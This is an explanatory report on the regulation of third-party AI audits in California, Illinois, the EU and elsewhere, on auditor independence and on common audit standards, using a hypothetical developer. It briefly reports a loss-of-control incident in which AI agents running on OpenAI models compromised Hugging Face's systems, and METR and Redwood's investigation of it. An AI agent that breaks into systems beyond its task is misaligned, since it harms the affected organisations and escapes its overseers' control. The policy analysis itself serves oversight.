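In September 2026 California became the first state to regulate who may audit AI, but it still does not require developers to get an audit. The two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, place almost all their obligations on auditors.

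AB 1405 sets up a public register. From January 2029, only those on it may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SecureBio's tests of what a model knows about virology therefore seem to fall outside the definition. If Larkfield asked SecureBio to confirm that Larkfield had followed its own published framework, SecureBio would probably have to register.

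According to Mondaq's summary, the law also requires auditors to report the audit's scope, results and limits, the repairs needed, and whether the company followed its own safety standards, and to provide supporting documents. They must keep the records for at least ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the register. An auditor can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) by demonstrating expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency judges them against criteria that it has yet to write. Before writing them, the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts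 and engineers from competing companies. A designated IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, but not on the companies it has examined.

Under the same text, no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to do business in the state, but there is a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq thinks this means courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the exact meaning unclear. This is far weaker than the broad protection from lawsuits that Brundage and colleagues warn against. An audit may also hurt the developer's case, since an injured person could use a report that listed unrepaired faults.

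Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought much of this work forward. The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). California could therefore approve auditors before Illinois begins to require audits.

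### Illinois and its annual audit

On 6 July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the bill that Linero and Kudon had criticised, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Most of the law follows the template of the Californian and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its most important addition is an annual audit, a requirement that California had twice declined to adopt.

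Larkfield would not currently be covered. It has enough revenue, but it trained Osier with only 6 × 10^25 operations. However, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts later training as well as the original run. If Larkfield used another 5 × 10^25 operations to improve Osier, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the act would apply. Suppose that Larkfield does this in 2027.

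The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when duties such as incident reporting begin. The framework becomes compulsory on 1 January 2028. Large developers must retain an auditor every year from that same day, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large developers if that is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

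The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use, and false statements. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as an audit of the act's obligations. An auditor who discovered that Larkfield had concealed an incident might have no clear duty to report it, unless the concealment also broke a promise in the framework.

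Larkfield writes that framework itself. The act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and the security of unreleased weights, but doesn't set a required level of safety for any of them. If Larkfield promises to stop 95% of dangerous requests and its filter stops only 81%, the auditor can find that it broke its promise. Larkfield could then lower the promise to 80%, publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and pass the next year's audit with the same filter.

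Cooley expects these audits to verify the "actual effectiveness" of measures against risk. Auditors can do this when a developer has committed to a measurable result, but they can verify much less when it has promised only "appropriate" safeguards. Because a broken promise can lead to a fine, the act gives developers a reason to promise less. It does not reward an ambitious framework, though one may still impress customers and insurers.

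The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever Larkfield has published under the act. Larkfield may impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and restricting copying and note-taking. These rules protect real secrets, but an auditor without copies or full notes will find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

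The clause mentions materials but not interviews, though Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people. Auditors could argue that interviews are implied, because their report must assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority, which documents alone seldom show. The clause also doesn't mention access to a version of the model without safeguards, or how to handle documents protected by legal privilege. Privilege may become an early source of disputes, since Cooley advises developers to review its role before the first audit.

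**Independence.** Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. Larkfield still chooses and pays its auditor. The act does not limit how many years the same firm may audit Larkfield, and it leaves unclear whether a firm that also sells Larkfield consulting has a forbidden financial interest.

Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". That phrase has a settled meaning for company accounts, but nobody has yet established what it means for frontier AI. This is the main reason Illinois does not yet have audits against a public standard.

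The auditor's report must state whether Larkfield has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, describe the methods used and the information reviewed, name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. "Substantially" leaves much to the auditor's judgement. One auditor might treat the head of safety's late signature as a minor lapse, while another might call it a material deviation and still conclude that Larkfield had substantially complied.

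**Redactions.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may black out what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state also gets the redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but Larkfield may again apply the permitted redactions.

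So the attorney general, who has to enforce the act, may know less about Larkfield than the auditor Larkfield pays. However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes obtain one. The attorney general could presumably seek Larkfield's unredacted report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

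**Penalties.** A large developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring the case.

Larkfield has annual revenue of $4 billion, so a $1 million fine would be 0.025% of its revenue for the year. A deeper audit might cost roughly as much as the fine, on Brundage and colleagues' loose estimates, so a company that cared only about money would gain little by complying in the first year. Repeated violations and bad publicity would cost more. Most large developers will probably comply anyway, but the fines are too small to be the reason.

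**Federal law.** The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state has designated it as suitable. To qualify, the federal rules must, among other things, require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The White House accord requires nothing, so it could not qualify. Congress could still pass a law that displaces state rules, and it has more than a year to do so before the first audit is due.

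### Moving towards a public standard

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would already apply to Osier if Larkfield sold it in Europe. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by deliberately attacking it, but the act allows the company's own staff to do the work. European lawmakers could have required independent audits, as they did for very large online platforms in the Digital Services Act.

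Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, as one way of showing that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories undertake to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Only a few hundred specialists do this work full time, so developers may use the second exception more often than the drafters hoped.

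The European regulator receives more information than Illinois will. Signatories to the code give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But each signatory writes its own framework and decides what level of risk it will accept. The code standardises the process much more than the result, so it falls between a company's own plan and a full public standard.

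Under the timetable adopted in 2024, these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would cost Larkfield $120 million, which is 120 times the highest fine for a first violation in Illinois.

California may go further. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that Newsom's executive order asked experts whether the state should place IVOs inside frontier laboratories and have them verify the safety documents that companies now file unchecked. The order also asked the experts to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. McCandlish had said that the attack escaped regulation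 because of the compute threshold. A lower threshold might not have been enough, because under the current definition, which Illinois borrowed, a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

On 18 November, Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich published their recommendations. They propose that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and that developers undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News. Under such a rule, Larkfield could no longer pass by lowering its promise from 95% to 80%, provided the state's standard covered the filter.

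Under further proposals reported by CalMatters, the state would license auditors and could assign them to companies. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system if its developer refused to act.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will soon succeed Newsom. Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His promise did not include compulsory audits, which are the part of the plan that would cost developers money every year.

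### Approval before release

Vietnam has the most extensive requirements, at least on paper. According to Cooley, its AI law requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment, and again after significant changes. The law classifies particular systems by risk, so a general-purpose model might face these checks in one use but not another.

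The EU also requires a conformity assessment before certain high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education, go on sale. Suppliers assess many of these systems themselves, so a system can pass without an outsider approving its release.

Illinois has a rule that resembles a licence. From January 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement and have paid a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether the model is safe. A developer that operates without a current statement must pay $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

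The Californian experts' shutdown power would instead apply to dangerous systems already in use. It could be effective against a model that runs on its developer's computers, but would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. California, New York and Illinois don't require an outside check before a company puts the weights online.

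## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

The Illinois act will require Larkfield to hire an auditor but let it choose which one. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily usually wants to convince somebody, such as a hospital or an insurer, and a notoriously lenient auditor wouldn't help. If the law requires the audit, the company needs only a report that the law accepts. Suppose two firms qualify, and only one of them would treat the head of safety's late signature as a harmless slip. Larkfield has good reason to hire that firm. Auditors can foresee that a reputation for leniency will bring in business, even without bribery.

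### Fees, access, staff and beliefs

Auditors can lack independence from a developer because they rely on it for money or future access, have people in common with it, or share its worldview.

Funding is the most familiar problem. When Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026, it agreed to pay for the work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report could damage a commercial relationship that goes well beyond the evaluation. Anthropic has said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should not hold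 shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, AFP reports. But it cannot do its work unless the companies give it access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers keep working with them, CalMatters reports.

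METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how this pressure works. The two nonprofits went to OpenAI to find out how agents running on its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. After OpenAI commented on their draft, they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two groups stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

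SecureBio is in a weaker position because it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators and needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that after the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish, so both depend on the company it is reviewing.

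Auditors' access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

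Friendships and careers also tie auditors to the companies they audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. An auditor who hopes to work at Larkfield next year has a further reason to be lenient.

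Shared beliefs are the hardest to deal with, because an auditor can have no money, access or friendships at stake and still make the same mistakes as the developer. If Larkfield and its auditors all believe that biological weapons are the main danger, they may all neglect what Osier can do inside an agent program. Ties to effective altruism made officials in the Trump administration distrust many evaluators. Those ties could also make the evaluators too trusting of a developer that talks about safety the way they do.

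### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required outside audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors whose reports proved inaccurate.

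Even so, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, a random 233 came under the new system, while 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

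- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never competed for the audits they checked.
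- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

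Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. The reduction was clear for water but not for air, and it came mostly from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above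 the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect. The experiment is also evidence against relying on either of two popular remedies alone. Gujarat could already revoke auditors' certificates and limited how many years in a row an auditor could audit the same plant, but auditors still filed false reports.

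### What would work for AI

Paying auditors centrally would be the easiest part to copy. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $2 million a year from Larkfield, enough for a deeper audit at the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates. The auditor's income would also no longer depend on pleasing Larkfield.

Random assignment would work less well with so few organisations. In the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year. If an AI law covered six developers and only four auditors qualified, each auditor would return to Larkfield about every four years on average. A purely random draw might also send biology specialists to a company whose most worrying model is good at hacking. The assigning authority could reduce this problem by first assembling teams with a suitable mix of skills and then drawing among them.

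Back-checks would need a different design. With six audits a year, repeating one in five would mean about one repeat a year, which would reveal little about most auditors. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the findings within every audit. If the auditors reported that Osier's filter had stopped 162 of 200 dangerous requests, the second team could send the same requests to a saved copy of the version the auditors tested, in case Larkfield had changed the filter since. This method suits test results and records, but it would help less with judgements such as whether the head of safety has real authority, because a second team might disagree without being more accurate.

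Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. A second team can check a pollution reading by taking its own, but nobody can measure whether Osier's yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in a million. Bonuses would therefore have to depend on the findings that a second team can check, and auditors might then neglect the judgements that matter more.

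Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on bad findings. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. The plants could not change the pollution limits, whereas Larkfield could respond to an honest audit by weakening its promise.

### A permanent check on auditors

The United States has a permanent body that checks the auditors of listed companies. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private nonprofit corporation supervised by the federal markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It decides which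 firms may audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, and investigates and fines auditors. Its inspectors also review samples of finished audits, every year at the largest firms and at least every three years at the others.

Congress limited the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

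Inspections still seem to help. Some countries refused to admit the board's inspectors, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the board could inspect with those it could not. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), he found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These are indirect measures of quality, since nobody rechecked the accounts as the colleges in Gujarat remeasured pollution, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways. But they suggest that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more willing to deliver bad news to the clients who pay them.

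Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. It would have far fewer audits to learn from than the accounting board, and would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors. It might also have little to inspect, because inspectors work largely from the auditor's files and Illinois lets Larkfield restrict copying and note-taking. A law that creates such a body should therefore also give auditors the right to keep adequate records in a secure place.

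Credit-rating agencies had no comparable inspector before the 2008 financial crisis. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the customer-facing team that issued the ratings, so lack of expertise was not the whole problem. The size of the disagreement between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

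### The evaluators' own terms

AI evaluators have set out the conditions they want. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations, published on the day that Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. More than 100 people signed it at first, and more than 200 had done so by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It asks every frontier company to accept at least five conditions:

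1. Evaluators control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on their findings.
2. Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access. They can speak directly to the company's board, and companies may redact reports only for limited reasons and within a limited time.
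4. Companies do not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Accenture would probably fail the first condition as an auditor of Anthropic because it has other business with the company. METR comes closer to meeting all five. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge redactions, but it has no access to the model architecture. Under the letter, a developer may pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The auditors in Gujarat show why this may be too weak, since an auditor whom the client can replace next year has a reason to report favourably even if the contract does not require it.

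Many of the letter's signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from wider access and steadier funding, so its conditions deserve close examination. But the events of October support its demand that evaluators have editorial control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's position in some of those talks appeared to have softened. Anthropic says the description does not fit all its discussions, but it still reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators that are new to it. OpenAI says it does not seek approval over full reports. The letter has no legal force, so each evaluator must negotiate these conditions. AEF-1, the voluntary standard, sets some of them, and a law could impose more.

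### Six remedies and their costs

The main proposals address different kinds of dependence, roughly as follows.

| Remedy | Fees | Future access | Shared staff | Shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Strong | None | None | None |
| Assignment by the state | Strong, with fixed pay | Strong, if access is compulsory | Weak | Weak |
| Revocable licences | Weak | None | Weak | None |
| Limit on revenue from one client | Moderate | None | None | None |
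| Cooling-off periods | None | None | Strong | Weak |
| Several auditors with equal access | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong, if they really differ |

Pooled fees and outside assignment have the best evidence behind them, because Gujarat combined the two. But somebody has to control the pool. If developers do, auditors will hesitate to offend the industry, and if politicians do, auditors will depend on politicians. Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. However, no insurer could cover the losses from a global catastrophe, so insurers have less reason to care about the worst outcomes. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a payment model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

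California's expert panel proposed a surcharge on the audit fees developers pay, but the money would go to a public computing programme rather than a pool for auditors.

Having the state assign auditors, which the panel also suggested, carries political risks. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Officials who choose which auditors get access to a company can also favour compliant ones. Choosing auditors at random from a published list would limit that power, though officials would still decide who is on the list.

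California's panel also wants licences that the state can revoke, and legislators in Virginia have asked a commission to study licensing. The threat of revocation is least credible when auditors are scarce. If a state had licensed only four auditors and one turned out to be careless, revoking its licence could leave several developers unable to meet their deadline. Fines, or a ban on the individuals responsible, would be easier to use.

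Financial regulators watch for auditors who depend too much on one client. European rules treat it as a concern if one listed company provides more than 15% of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row. If 15% were a strict limit, an auditor would need at least seven clients, and one that works only for frontier developers might never find that many. A large accounting firm would easily meet the limit, even if it sold Larkfield a great deal of other work. The limit would therefore favour the firms with the least specialised knowledge, unless it also counted other business with the client.

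Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. But former employees often know best where a developer's weaknesses are, and a general ban would remove them from an already small profession. Developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would require more auditors, who are scarce, and make companies harder to compare. A narrower cooling-off rule could bar Larkfield's former staff from auditing Larkfield but let them audit its rivals, with safeguards for Larkfield's secrets.

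Using several auditors is the only one of the six proposals that does much about shared beliefs. It costs more and gives more people access to dangerous information. A developer might also quote whichever auditor gave the most favourable assessment. Publishing the auditors' disagreements would help, but only if they have equal rights to publish. Under Anthropic's tiers, METR could publish its view of a biological risk without permission, while SecureBio, which specialises in the subject, could not.

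### Enough people for the work

At the end of 2025, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, according to Brundage and colleagues. Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart had far less. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But new staff still need time to learn the work, and AI developers can hire the same people.

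Whether a few hundred specialists are enough depends on the kind of audit. If a law covered eight developers and each audit took ten specialists four months, the audits would take 320 person-months, or about 27 people working full time for a year. If each developer instead had to host three permanent teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the teams would need 144 people, perhaps half of everyone who does this work full time.

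Large accounting firms and specialist evaluators are among the groups best placed to provide auditors, but they have different weaknesses. In a Korea Times article, James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company, argue that large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules but would struggle to integrate knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluators have that knowledge, but they mostly test models and do not certify compliance. The Malackowskis also think evaluators' research relationships with developers would disqualify them in Illinois. That seems too broad, because the state's act forbids financial interests, not research ties as such.

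Since Illinois lets auditors contract with specialists, an accounting firm could check Larkfield's records and sign the report while an evaluator tests the filter. This would use both groups' skills, but the firm might not fully understand the conclusions it signs. The evaluator should have the right to publish a dissent if the final report softens its findings.

Government institutes often have security expertise that private auditors lack, and they don't need Larkfield's fees, but their present staff couldn't audit every developer each year. It would be better for them to re-test a sample of private auditors' findings, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, provided that the law protected their access from political changes.

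Illinois will probably begin its audits before AI auditing is an established profession. The Malackowskis point out that the act sets up no licence, register or board for auditors. If there is a shortage, a government can excuse developers who cannot find a qualified auditor, as the European code does, or accept unqualified auditors. Excusing developers at least makes it clear that no proper audit took place, which a worthless report would hide. Regulators could also start with narrow audits of things a second team can check, such as whether Larkfield ran the promised tests and whether the head of safety signed before release. They could then add harder judgements as auditors gained experience.

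A reasonable argument for requiring audits before everything is ready is that few people will train for a profession that nobody has to hire. The Malackowskis cite the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they credit with building a profession around company accounts. But demand alone does not make auditors honest. When the experiment in Gujarat began in 2009, the state had required audits for 13 years, and plants could still buy a report for less than the cost of taking the measurements.

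## What a common audit standard contains and what it makes possible

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could show that an audit was wrong because everybody measured the same pollutants against the same legal limits. AI auditors have no comparable set of shared tests and limits. If one team finds Osier's filter adequate and another finds it dangerously weak, both may have worked honestly but disagreed about which requests to send and how many failures to tolerate. A common standard would settle both questions beforehand, but people who call for one may mean quite different documents.

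### Four things to standardise

An audit standard can fix the criteria, the process, the terms on which auditors work, or the form of the report.

| Part of the standard | What it settles | A possible rule for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | How good is good enough | The filter must stop at least 90% of dangerous biology requests |
| Process | How auditors gather and weigh evidence | Auditors send 2,000 requests, drawn at random from a pool that no developer has seen |
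| Access and independence | What auditors may see, and which ties they may have | Auditors get a version of Osier without the filter, and none of them has worked for Larkfield in the past four years |
| Form of the report | What readers learn | The report states the version tested, the share of requests stopped and the margin of error |

A standard can fix one of these and leave the rest open. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers only the form of the report, setting out how developers should disclose the results of chemical and biological tests. A developer could follow it perfectly even if its model did alarmingly well on those tests. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the steps of an audit, the terms of engagement and the structure of the report, but let auditors choose their methods and define criteria. Larkfield could then no longer decide how it is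 tested or what counts as passing, though two auditors might decide these differently.

A fixed criterion is also of little use without a fixed testing process. If the rule had specified only a 90% threshold, Osier's filter would have passed when tested on Larkfield's own requests and failed when tested on the auditors' new ones.

### Two companies and a late signature

Suppose Larkfield repairs its filter, which now stops 96% of dangerous requests. In its framework, Larkfield still promises to stop 95% and to have its head of safety sign before each release, but the head of safety again signs a day late. Brackwell, an invented rival, promises only to stop half of dangerous requests, and its framework doesn't mention signatures. Its filter stops 55%.

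An audit of whether each company followed its own plan, which is roughly what Illinois will require, would find that Larkfield deviated and Brackwell did not. A hospital that read only the conclusions would prefer Brackwell, even though Brackwell's filter lets through 45 of every 100 dangerous requests and Larkfield's lets through four.

Stricter rules on access and independence would make both audits more trustworthy without changing either conclusion. Requiring a standard report to include the share of requests stopped would help a careful reader, but the two auditors may have used different requests, so their figures might not be comparable.

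Standardising the process could even make things worse for Larkfield. Suppose both auditors send the same, harder requests, and Larkfield's filter stops 93% of them while Brackwell's stops 52%. Readers can compare the two figures, but Larkfield has now broken two promises and Brackwell still hasn't broken any.

The verdicts reverse only when both developers are judged by common criteria. If every filter must stop 90% of the common requests, Larkfield's passes and Brackwell's fails. If every developer must also get a senior signature before release, Larkfield got its signature a day late and Brackwell never asked for one.

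Under a shared minimum, Larkfield would gain nothing in the audit by staying above 90%. To address this, the law could also hold each company to any higher promise in its own framework, and auditors could publish the figures along with the verdicts.

There are reasonable arguments for letting companies write their own criteria. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach, in which developers design their own risk practices and government bodies check their claims. Developers have much of the expertise, and the report warns that premature rules could entrench ineffective policies. These arguments are stronger for letting Larkfield decide how to build its filter than for letting Brackwell decide how much danger other people should accept.

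### What else common criteria allow

Common criteria also make findings easier to reproduce, if the standard accounts for chance. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the dangerous requests in the pool. An auditor who draws 200 at random will usually get a result between 86% and 94%, so two careful auditors could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same filter. With 2,000 requests, the usual range narrows to between 88.7% and 91.3%. A standard therefore needs a minimum sample size and a rule for borderline results. It also needs a definition of a dangerous request, which would have settled Larkfield's objection about the textbook questions in advance.

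Audit results get harder to reproduce as audits cover more. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several AI agents working together, adds more and more sources of variation.

Whoever supervises the auditors also needs to know what they were supposed to do. If a standard requires 2,000 requests and an auditor sent only 50, an inspector can show that the auditor fell short. Without a required number, the inspector can only disagree with the auditor's choice. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) therefore proposes a single body for the EU that would publish evaluation standards, approve outside evaluators and audit their methods and results.

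The main attraction of a common standard for developers is legal certainty. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing collection of American schemes. Connecticut has started a pilot in which up to five organisations may assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. In many of the laws and bills, legislators acknowledge that the necessary standards don't yet exist. Under separate standards, Larkfield could end up paying for several audits of the same filter and getting different results. A single audit might satisfy all the laws if they referred to the same standard.

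The same argument applies between countries. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued a best practice document for third-party evaluators. But few governments currently require an audit that a foreign report could replace. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party; some allow both.

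Recognition has limits even where governments want it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not transfer automatically to another country or group of users, because the risks change with the setting. For example, a filter that stops 93% of requests in English may do much worse in Swahili.

A government that accepts foreign audits may also be unable to check them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the network's joint tests. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Swahili. The published record does not show Kenya ever running the models itself. A shared standard would let Kenya recognise a foreign audit but would not give it the ability to repeat one.

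### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU has already tried compulsory audits with largely open criteria. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Nineteen companies published the first reports at the end of 2024.

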